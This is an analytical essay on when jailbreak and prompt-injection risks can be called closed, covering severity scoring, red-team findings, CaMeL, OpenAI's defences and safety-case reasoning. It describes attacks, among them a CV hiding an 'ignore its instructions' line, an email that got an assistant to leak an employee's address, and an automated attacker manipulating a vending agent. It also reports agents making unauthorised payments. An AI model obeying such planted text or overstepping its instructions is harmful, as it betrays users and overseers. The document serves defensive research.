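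The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw just before that would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak scores zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

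Measuring a jailbreak's severity against the tools currently available makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it complicates a claim that the problem is under control. Severity can fall because a competitor has released a dangerous model, even if the developer's own safeguards have not improved. Koessler and colleagues raised a similar problem when they asked whether the baseline for a risk should include AI systems already in use. An institution that tracks severity should also report results against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on the day it made the claim.

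The discoverability factor is also a problem, because a method that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero on it. A universal jailbreak could therefore be rated below critical mainly because its finder has not disclosed it, even though someone else may find the same method a week later.

The quality of the answers an attacker gets also matters. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced the model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker might get past the safeguards and still receive bad advice. But the loss varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expected attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

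### Jailbreak claims at launch

Within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Hall's company had its 11 working jailbreaks on the first day. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.

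These statements can all be true because a jailbreak in the ordinary sense only has to get past a refusal, while a critical one must score high on the factors above. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets a reply inside that margin has bypassed the safeguard without getting anything dangerous.

A report by Amazon researchers shows how much the difference can matter. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the American government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On the draft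 scale, that would mean little or no capability gain. The government evidently gave the bypass more weight, at least at first, and the two sides had no agreed scale for judging it.

The September claim about Fable 5.1 rests partly on judgements of this kind. Trajectory Labs, an outside company under contract, spent about 74 hours attacking the model and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that all 11 involved only requests its policy allows. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well unaided, but testing this would have been more convincing. An independent reviewer should make such judgements, because a developer that assesses its own failures can report zero breaks by classifying each one as allowed use.

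Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, but it searched for only 74 hours. Taken alone, that result puts the upper limit on the rate of finding one at about one per 25 hours of testing. Other evidence supports a stronger claim. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon, and Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on only two of 200 questions. Fable 5.1's safeguards also resemble those of Fable 5, which testers had attacked for thousands of hours in total. UK AISI was among those earlier testers, but Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without sending it to the institute. That model, Mythos 5.1, is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards.

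The finding also covers only hacking. It provides no evidence about biological weapons, for which Anthropic uses separate classifiers.

### How fast a developer can repair the damage

Since someone will probably find another jailbreak, the time it stays usable matters as much as how hard it was to find. Suppose attackers find $f$ jailbreaks a year, the developer takes $d$ days to detect each one and $r$ days to repair it, and attackers use it $u$ times a day. The number of successful misuses in a year is roughly

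$$f \times (d + r) \times u$$

In an invented example, attackers find six jailbreaks and use each one 50 times a day. If each takes eight days to detect and two more to repair, the total is 3,000 misuses. Halving the repair time prevents 300 of them, while halving the detection time prevents 1,200. A company that advertises fixes within hours may therefore be measuring the less important delay. In practice, detection is likely to be slow for any jailbreak whose finder keeps it private.

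Anthropic's response to the Amazon report shows how long one real repair took. Within 18 days of the export controls, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Because this was an emergency and the model was switched off, 18 days isn't a good estimate of how long an ordinary repair takes. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and attackers can respond by changing theirs.

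Some preparations for faster repair are easy for outsiders to check. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes as unwelcome to customers but useful for studying jailbreaks. Longer retention helps investigators identify who used a jailbreak before the company knew about it, but it also gives everyone else somewhat less privacy.

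As with stolen data, though, a fast repair can't undo harm already done. If a jailbreak gives one competent group the missing steps for a biological weapon, fixing it within an hour may be too late.

### "Managed, not solved"

In its June statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that people would probably find universal ones eventually. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to catch the ones that worked. Many risks, such as online scams, are limited in this way but never eliminated.

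For mild harms, ongoing maintenance looks like a stable end state. Jailbreaks that produce insults or instructions for picking a lock are common enough for a developer's maintenance team to count them and notice an increase, and each does little enough harm that the developer can learn from its mistakes.

Weapons are a harder case because the developer can't learn from a series of small disasters. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Its listed protections are real-time classifiers, controls on who gets exemptions, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk to be "low but still not negligible".

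The layers are less reassuring if the same attackers can beat all of them. If classifiers stop 99 of every 100 attackers and monitoring catches nine in ten of the rest, one in 1,000 gets through. But an attacker skilled enough to beat the classifiers may also know how to avoid suspicion afterwards. If everyone who beats the first layer also beats the second, one in 100 gets through. Testing each layer separately won't distinguish these cases, so testers need to attack the complete system with monitoring switched on.

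"Low but still not negligible" is an honest description of the residual risk, but it doesn't justify declaring the problem solved, because it gives no number and Anthropic hasn't presented it as meeting a tolerable rate. The work also still looks like research rather than routine control. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had to move staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Each more capable model also makes an old kind of jailbreak more dangerous, so the public can end up worse off even if the defence stays equally hard to break.

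Someone who wanted to close part of the category could write a claim like this:

> Experts using the best public attack tools need at least 2,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in this model. This claim expires when the developer releases a new model, when anyone finds such a jailbreak, or after six months.

By the rule of three, showing that experts need at least 2,000 hours on average to find a jailbreak would take about 6,000 expert hours without a success. At $150 an hour, that would cost $900,000, which a large developer could afford. It is harder to say whether 2,000 hours is enough protection, since 50 people in a government weapons programme could work that many hours in a week. It might be enough against lone amateurs, as long as experts don't publish what they find. I wouldn't accept it as grounds for ending research on biological misuse.

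### Models that anyone can download

None of this applies to a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can be downloaded. The user can run the model on their own computer and leave out the classifiers. The developer can't watch for misuse, suspend an account or send a fix to every copy. Davies found such models 15 times easier to jailbreak than those available only through the developer's service. That figure may understate the difference, because someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

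A claim about a downloadable model should therefore cover what it can do after an attacker has modified it. One defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this was effective and selective in downloadable protein models, but might not survive retraining. The test for such a claim is to give experts the weights, a budget and relevant data, and measure how much dangerous ability they can add or restore.

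The standard of evidence should also be higher for downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw them if the claim turns out to be wrong. A company that discovers a universal jailbreak in its online service can switch the service off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for a much smaller problem. Attackers who have downloaded the weights can keep them for years and try each new technique as it is invented, even if the developer has dropped the claim under a lapse condition.

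## Prompt injection and closure by design

The claims about jailbreaks all depend on how hard an attacker tries, but some claims in software security don't. If a program has no way to carry out a command hidden in a customer's name, an attacker with a million attempts does no better than an attacker with one. An institution can then close the category by design, because the system can't do the harm. This is the strongest ground for closure, and the best-known example is SQL injection, which has a similar name to prompt injection.

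### How programmers fixed SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types between the quotation marks of this command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'`

A visitor who types `Ada` gets Ada's record, but one who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's record.

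Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database parses the command before the text is filled in, so the text can't add a condition. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody. The programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type or keep a list of suspicious phrases up to date.

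The fix for SQL injection took a long time to spread. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, which protect even programmers who have never heard of the problem, and the attack is now rare on websites.

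SQL injection persists where programmers don't use the fix. In 2026, a Check Point bulletin mentioned a new SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' access keys in LiteLLM, software that companies use to route requests to AI models. One unsafe query is enough to create a flaw, even if all the others are safe. Parameters can't stand in for some parts of a command, such as the name of a table, so programmers still sometimes paste text into those parts. SQL injection is therefore solved in the sense that a working method of prevention exists, but some websites are still vulnerable. A company can check its own code, though, by having a program search for pasted commands and reject new ones, which counts as routine control in the sense used here.

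Cross-site request forgery in some ways resembles prompt injection more closely. A user who is logged into a bank opens a malicious page in another tab. The page makes the browser send the bank a transfer request, and the browser attaches the user's login cookie, so the request looks like the user's own. Websites prevent this by putting a random secret in their forms, which the malicious page can't read, and rejecting requests that lack it. Many web frameworks do this automatically, but a developer who switches the check off, or handles a request outside the framework, brings the weakness back.

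Memory errors have a similar remedy. In a buffer overflow, a program copies an input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, possibly with the attacker's instructions. Languages such as Rust rule out most of these errors automatically, and David C cites ARM processors that tag memory by its purpose and enforce the tags. A Rust programmer can still turn off some checks in sections marked "unsafe", but reviewers then know where to look. Old code in other languages stays vulnerable until someone rewrites or isolates it.

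### Why the fix doesn't carry over to language models

David C imagines a recruitment system that prompts a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The developer thinks of the CV as data, just as the website's programmer thinks of a customer's name as data. But the model receives the developer's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (pieces of text) and predicts what comes next. Unlike the database, it has no separate step that fixes the command before the data is read.

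Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the right source, mark outside text as data, or add a tool to detect attacks. David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder, but says they all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. A trained model is only unlikely to obey the text in the CV, whereas a database can't run the text in the gap. He is particularly sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can endlessly reword an attack.

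David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. The browser in a request forgery is one example, and the secret in the form protects it. David C thinks language models have no similar fix, so developers should assume that attackers will sometimes confuse the model and should restrict what it can do. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good place to use a language model.

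David C argues convincingly against guarantees based on the model alone, but his argument is weaker as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed. People have no hard boundary between reading and obeying either, yet few would resign because an email told them to. A model could likewise become very difficult to confuse without ever having the boundary he says is missing. His argument also does not rule out guarantees about the software around the model, where he thinks developers should put most of their effort.

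He recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email can then do only what the developer would let the stranger do directly. Ordinary software can enforce the rule, so no wording in the email can get around it. However, users often want a stranger's email to affect something important. For example, someone who asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice wants the plumber's email to determine a payment.

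### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to make tasks like this safe. It follows what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the "Dual LLM pattern", which splits the work between a trusted model and a quarantined one. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice if it is under £200.

1. The trusted model sees the request and the list of available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, gets the amount and the account number from it, and makes the payment if the amount is below 200.
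2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number. It has no tools, so it can't send or pay anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its origin. The account number now carries a label showing that it came from an outside email.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow payments only to accounts that the user has already approved, and otherwise ask the user.

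If the email also contains an instruction to forward every invoice to an attacker, the quarantined model may try to follow it. The invoices still won't be forwarded, because the model can return only two values and the program has no forwarding step. The design guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the plan, however it is worded.

Outside text can still change the values. If the email gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, the program will run as written with the wrong number in it. Only the policy can then stop the payment, which is why the labels matter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts them with sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach on a computer or network. A sandbox that allows email also allows a plausible email containing confidential data. CaMeL can block that email based on where the data came from.

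The guarantee holds only if the user's request contains no untrusted text. If the user pastes in a web page containing an attack, the trusted model will read it. The assistant must also keep the labels when it stores information. If it saves a summary of an email as one of the user's own notes, it could later treat an attacker's words as trusted. Every tool also needs a sensible policy, and a company could easily forget to write one.

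The software that runs the plans has to be sound too. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the remaining features, such as error handling, make it hard to prove where information can flow. For example, if a plan stops with an error whenever an email contains no invoice, an outsider who can see whether the next step happened learns something about the email. The paper proposes using a purpose-built programming language instead, with simple conditions and loops that always end.

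*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes two flaws of this general kind, which Microsoft disclosed in Semantic Kernel, its agent-building software. A prompt injection could run unauthorised code because of how the software turned a model's output into tool calls. Engineers can fix a bug like this permanently, but an attacker whose wording no longer fools a model can try different wording.

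Attackers have another route when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attacker who plants instructions in a database, which one agent then passes to another. If the second agent treats the first one's message as a trusted request, its trusted model reads the attacker's words. Cross also reports that OpenAI's testers, in simulated environments, found planted instructions that agents copied into their own emails, files and Slack posts. To stop that, the labels would have to stay attached to every message between agents.

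CaMeL also makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, it was much more secure than three simpler defences: withholding tools that a task doesn't seem to need, marking outside text as data, and repeating the user's request after that text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest".

However, an average loss can hide which tasks the design can't do. CaMeL suits tasks that the trusted model can plan before any model reads the outside content. It doesn't suit "Do whatever my manager's email asks" or most browsing, in which the agent chooses each click after reading the current page. An invoice assistant could therefore qualify for closure by design years before a browser agent.

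The developer of the invoice assistant might claim that no outside text can cause a payment to an account the user hasn't approved. A reviewer would inspect the payment policy, the code that enforces it and every route to the payment tool. The claim would lapse whenever the developer added a tool or edited the policy. It would not cover an email that makes the assistant pay an approved account the wrong amount, so the developer would need a separate rule for that.

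### OpenAI's approach: expect some attacks to work

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Its later post, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), compares an agent to a customer service worker whom some customers will try to fool. A company limits the refunds each employee can give because it doesn't expect its staff to see through every lie.

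The post includes an email that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring, but along with routine tasks it instructs the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system", and states that the assistant has full authorisation. The attack worked half the time in testing. It would be hard to filter because nothing in the text is obviously malicious, and recognising the attack requires knowing whether the company has such a system. OpenAI says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss attacks this well developed.

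OpenAI looks for combinations of a *source*, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a *sink*, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, reading a web page is a source, and sending information to a third party is a sink. A safeguard called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

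CaMeL restricts what outside text can influence from the start, whereas OpenAI lets the agent read and plan freely and then checks the routes by which data could leave. OpenAI's approach suits a browser agent much better because it doesn't require a plan in advance. But OpenAI has to find every such route, and Safe Url has to recognise each leak. When Safe Url asks for confirmation, the result also depends on a user who may be in the habit of approving requests without reading them.

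A test on a vending machine in OpenAI's office shows how much the damage from an attack depends on where the developer sets the limits. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against the AI agent that ran the machine. GPT-Red got the agent to cancel another customer's order, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the minimum allowed, and order an item worth over $100 to sell at the same price. Both prices were within the machine's limit. A minimum of, say, 80% of each item's cost would have kept the loss on each sale to at most 20% of that cost.

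The history of computer viruses offers some support for this approach. Willison doubts that ordinary users ever learned to avoid viruses, and thinks they have been controlled much better on phones, which tightly restrict what software can do.

### What OpenAI's robustness figures measure

OpenAI also tries to make its models harder to fool. It trained GPT-Red against several models at once, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the other models for resisting them while finishing their tasks. GPT-Red then successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train later models.

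OpenAI also tests the models with GPT-Red. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through outside content, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), about the models that ChatGPT's paying and free users get. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the publication, gives scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates for the previous generation.

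| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% |

Attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra, so a claim about "GPT-6" would mean little without the full name of the model. GPT-6 Luna also did worse than the previous Luna, though that might be because OpenAI changes its tests from time to time.

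The earlier example allowed one successful attack in 30,000 encounters. At the rates in the table, about 63 would succeed against Astra and about 860 against GPT-6 Sol. The percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments and, as TechRepublic notes, don't measure the chance of a breach in use, so these figures aren't forecasts.

The figures could also overstate the models' resistance to attack, since GPT-Red helped to train them. In an outside test, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public contests. Within 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks therefore seem to have been harder for Astra to resist than GPT-Red's, although the scenarios also differed. The improvement over GPT-5.6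 Sol looks real in both tests.

Astra also scored 99.99% on OpenAI's test of *direct* attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-6 Sol got the same score but still fails about one in 35 indirect attacks, so someone could easily quote 99.99% as the headline figure for a model that is still vulnerable to indirect attacks.

### Whether two layers fail independently

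Developers who can't guarantee any single safeguard usually combine several. Suppose a detector misses 5% of attacks, and the model obeys 5% of attacks when it has no detector. If the two fail independently, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get past both, or 1 in 400. In general, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $r$ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 5%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the combined rate from 0.25% to 1.2%. If the layers always miss the same attacks, the correlation is 1 and the combined rate is 5%, so the second layer adds nothing.

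Some correlation is likely even if the layers have no software in common, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that 90% of attacks are crude and each layer misses 1% of them. The other 10% are sophisticated, and each layer misses 41% of those. Each layer still misses 5% overall. But even if the layers fail independently within each group, the share of attacks that beats both is

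$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.41^2 \approx 1.7\%$$

That is nearly seven times the figure a developer would get by multiplying the two averages. An attacker who sends only sophisticated attacks gets past both layers about 17% of the time.

Anthropic's coding results for Opus 5 show a hint of this pattern. With probes added, the standard attacker succeeded about 15% as often as it did against the model alone, and the stronger attacker about 20% as often.

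The Astra system card contains a clearer example, though it concerns agents that overstep their instructions without any attacker. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised payments. It then gave the models a written policy saying when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.8% to 8.0%. The same proportional reduction would have lowered Astra's rate from 3.4% to about 1.4%, but it dropped only to 3.0%. Astra, the better-trained model, had probably already stopped making most of the mistakes that the policy prevents. A developer who assumed the policy would help Astra as much as it helped the older model would have expected only about half as many bad outcomes as Astra produced.

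To find out whether two layers fail independently, testers can run the second layer on the attacks that beat the first. Out of 10,000 attacks, a first layer that misses 5% lets 500 through. If the second layer also misses 5% and fails independently, about 25 of those should get past it. In the example with crude and sophisticated attacks, about 170 would. A test of this size would easily distinguish the two outcomes.

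As with jailbreaks, testers also have to test the complete system against an adaptive attacker and count an attack as successful only if it gets past every layer. They should also look for reasons the layers might fail together. Two detectors are less likely to catch each other's misses if they were built from the same language model or trained on the same collection of attacks.

Pairing a model with a spending limit works better than pairing it with a second model. Text that manipulates the model has no effect on a correctly programmed limit, and a bug in the limit doesn't make the model easier to manipulate. The limit doesn't make successful manipulation rarer, but it caps the loss from each success. A developer can also check the limit by reading a page of code, while checking a second model requires another round of attack tests.

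### Is prevention impossible?

In July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", though developers were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader commented that the paper Schneier relied on was really about jailbreaks. The reader found it plausible that current models, which take in a single stream of text, could always be confused to some extent, but thought that models with other architectures might not be.

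Another commenter, Clive Robinson, defended the impossibility claim by arguing that two parties who share some information can always hide a message from a third who is watching the channel, so no filter on a model's input or output can catch every planted instruction. This is a good argument against relying on filters, but it doesn't affect CaMeL's central guarantee, which doesn't depend on detecting the message. An attacker can send the quarantined model any hidden instruction, but that model has no tools to carry it out.

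A new architecture might give a model separate inputs for instructions and data, with marks that no one could forge by writing text. An attacker could then no longer disguise an email as a message from the developer. But a useful model has to use data in its decisions, so developers would still need evidence that the model never treats the marked data as a command.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent deception. A fraudulent email saying that a supplier's bank details have changed contains no command, yet it can fool an accountant who knows whose instructions to follow. Similarly, parameterised queries don't stop a visitor from entering a false address, but that isn't considered SQL injection. A different architecture might eliminate prompt injection if the term means only obeying planted commands. But if it covers every way in which outside content can mislead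 an agent, as OpenAI's comparison with social engineering suggests, eliminating it seems about as likely as eliminating fraud. An institution that wants to declare the category solved has to say which definition it is using.

A developer can close part of the problem today without first settling the general dispute over prompt injection. A program that summarises web pages and has no other tools can't send anyone's money to a stranger, whatever the pages contain. Nobody has a comparable design for an agent that reads anything on the web and can use all of its user's accounts. David C fears that companies will build such agents into most of their software anyway and repeat the wave of breaches caused by SQL injection, for which website owners at least had a complete fix available.

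## Deciding whether to close, and who decides

Few AI products come with a guarantee by design, so whoever closes a risk category usually has to accept some chance of being wrong. Test results alone can't determine how small that chance should be, because that also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument for this. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, most people would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive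 risk.

The rule of three involves a choice of this kind, since its 95% confidence level is only a convention. Rudner quotes a statistician who saw "nothing sacred" in the usual levels. A developer who wanted to show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 30,000 would need about 207,000 trials without a failure, rather than 90,000.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of dangerous virus. The same probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who just declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. If the scientist always applied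 the doctor's standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 96% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 96%. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. For example, physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability.

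In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas replies more practically that scientists make risky choices long before anyone calculates a probability. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990, with different results. The last group, seven pathologists assembled by a contractor at the paper industry's request, settled disagreements over some slides by majority vote. Classifying borderline growths as harmless makes dioxin look safer, while classifying them as cancerous makes it look more dangerous. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules. A regulator who sees only the final probability can't take account of such choices.

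AI testers make similar choices when they decide whether a reply counts as a successful attack. Anthropic made one when it decided that all 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1 involved only permitted requests. Hiding the developer's name from graders would help, but Douglas points out that blinding can fail. The pathologists could recognise the rats on high doses by other damage to the animals' livers, and an experienced grader might recognise a model by its style.

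The dispute continues. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's argument had faults but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

On closure, though, Rudner and Jeffrey disagree less than they seem to. Jeffrey's main complaint was that nobody can judge the harm of wrongly accepting a hypothesis without knowing what people will do as a result. Closing a risk category is a definite action with known effects on staffing and testing, so an institution can estimate the harm a mistake would do. It is sensible for testers to report the chance that the claim is false, along with the judgement calls behind it, and for someone else to decide how low that chance has to be.

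### A rule for closing

Let $S$ be the amount that closing the category saves, and $p$ the chance that the claim is false. If it is false, closing causes an extra loss of $L$ a month for the $d$ months until someone notices, and rebuilding the research effort then costs $R$. Closing is worthwhile on average if

$$S > p\,(Ld + R)$$

or, equivalently, if $p$ is below $S/(Ld+R)$.

Suppose, with invented figures, that closing saves \$10 million, a mistaken closure costs \$40 million a month until the institution notices, and rebuilding the research effort costs \$20 million. If the institution would take six months to notice, the mistake costs \$260 million in total, so it should close only if $p$ is below 3.8%. If it would notice within a month, the total is \$60 million, and $p$ can be as high as 16.7%.

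Detecting mistakes faster can therefore justify closing on weaker evidence. In an earlier example, there was a 10% chance that an attack method the testers didn't have would beat an agent. At that level of doubt, closing makes sense only if the institution would notice a mistake within two months. Cutting the delay from six months to one would lower the expected loss by \$20 million, which is twice what closing saves.

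The rule's result also depends on who does the calculation. A company saves the whole \$10 million, but its customers and the public may bear most of the losses. If only \$4 million of the monthly loss falls on the company, it could justify closing by its own calculation with $p$ as high as 22.7%, even with a six-month delay.

Estimating $p$ is the hardest part. A test that finds no failures isn't enough to estimate it, because the rule of three doesn't give the probability that a claim is true. For the most serious harms, no realistic test could show that $p$ is low enough. If a mistake could cause \$100 billion of damage, saving \$10 million would justify closing only if $p$ were below 0.01%. It is hard to see how anyone could support such a figure for jailbreaks that help people make biological weapons.

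Averages may also be too optimistic when there is an attacker. Jeffrey discussed a more cautious rule, minimax, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case. He thought it too pessimistic for general use because it treats nature as an opponent that deliberately chooses whatever hurts people most. He accepted that it might suit some situations but couldn't say which. Jailbreaks and prompt injection seem like good candidates because they involve a real opponent. Applied strictly, minimax would almost never allow closure. A milder version would keep the rule above but base $L$ on a skilled attacker who finds the weakness and exploits it fully.

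### When to stop looking for a weed

Conservation managers face a similar decision when they have seen no trace of an invasive plant for several years. A few plants may have escaped notice, and buried seeds can survive for a long time. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, call the idea of being certain "fanciful". Managers often declared eradication ad hoc, or when the chance that the plant was still there fell below an arbitrary 1% or 5%. Regan and colleagues instead recommend stopping when the expected cost of more surveys outweighs the expected benefit of keeping the plant from spreading again.

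Unlike their calculation, which allows for a search that misses the plant, the closure rule above assumes that keeping a category open would prevent the whole loss. If another year of research would find only half of the hidden failures, it would prevent only about half of the expected loss, and the institution could close with $p$ as high as 7.7% instead of 3.8%. Taken literally, this adjustment lets an institution with weak researchers close sooner, so the institution should first ask whether a better team would find more.

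The answer can depend heavily on how people estimate $p$. In *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, Rout and McCarthy (2008) reanalysed the data on one of the weeds, bitterweed. Regan and colleagues had calculated that managers should stop after three years without a sighting. Rout and McCarthy instead estimated the chance of survival from the record of past sightings, and got 11 years. An institution that closes a risk category should publish its method for estimating $p$ and check whether another reasonable method would change the decision.

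Closing too late is also a mistake. Rout and McCarthy count monitoring a weed that is already gone as a waste of resources. In AI safety, the greater loss is probably the work that researchers could have done on other problems. Suppose a team costs \$10 million a year but would prevent \$30 million of harm if it worked on something else. Then $S$ is \$30 million rather than \$10 million, and the institution could close with $p$ as high as 11.5%, even with a six-month delay. For example, it would be a mistake to keep researchers working on whether a legal tool's citations exist after 300,000 clean lookups.

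Excessive caution also burdens users with warnings, confirmation requests and refusals that no longer serve a purpose. Douglas argues similarly about dioxin that too many false alarms impose needless costs on industry, too many misses harm public health, and it isn't plausible to care about only one of these errors. A larger and more accurate test can reduce both, but even a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about \$3 million.

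### Safety cases and unanswered doubts

A safety case can show where an estimate of $p$ comes from. Six British industries use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. The developer describes the whole system and where it will run, then lists the outcomes it must prevent. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders can't steal the model. It then divides the system into parts and argues that each is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes alone. Finally, it considers how the parts could cause harm together.

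Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument that a developer can use:

| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions |
| Control | The restrictions around the AI prevent the harm |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe |

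CaMeL supports a control argument, because the software around the model limits what planted instructions can do. Training a model to ignore such instructions supports a trustworthiness argument. That argument is harder to establish, because the model has to behave well in situations nobody tested.

A defeater is a specific reason why part of the argument might be wrong. The developer writes each one down next to the claim it challenges, and can then answer it with evidence, narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or leave it unanswered. Leaving a defeater unanswered is acceptable as long as the developer says so in the safety case and someone estimates how likely the defeater is to be correct.

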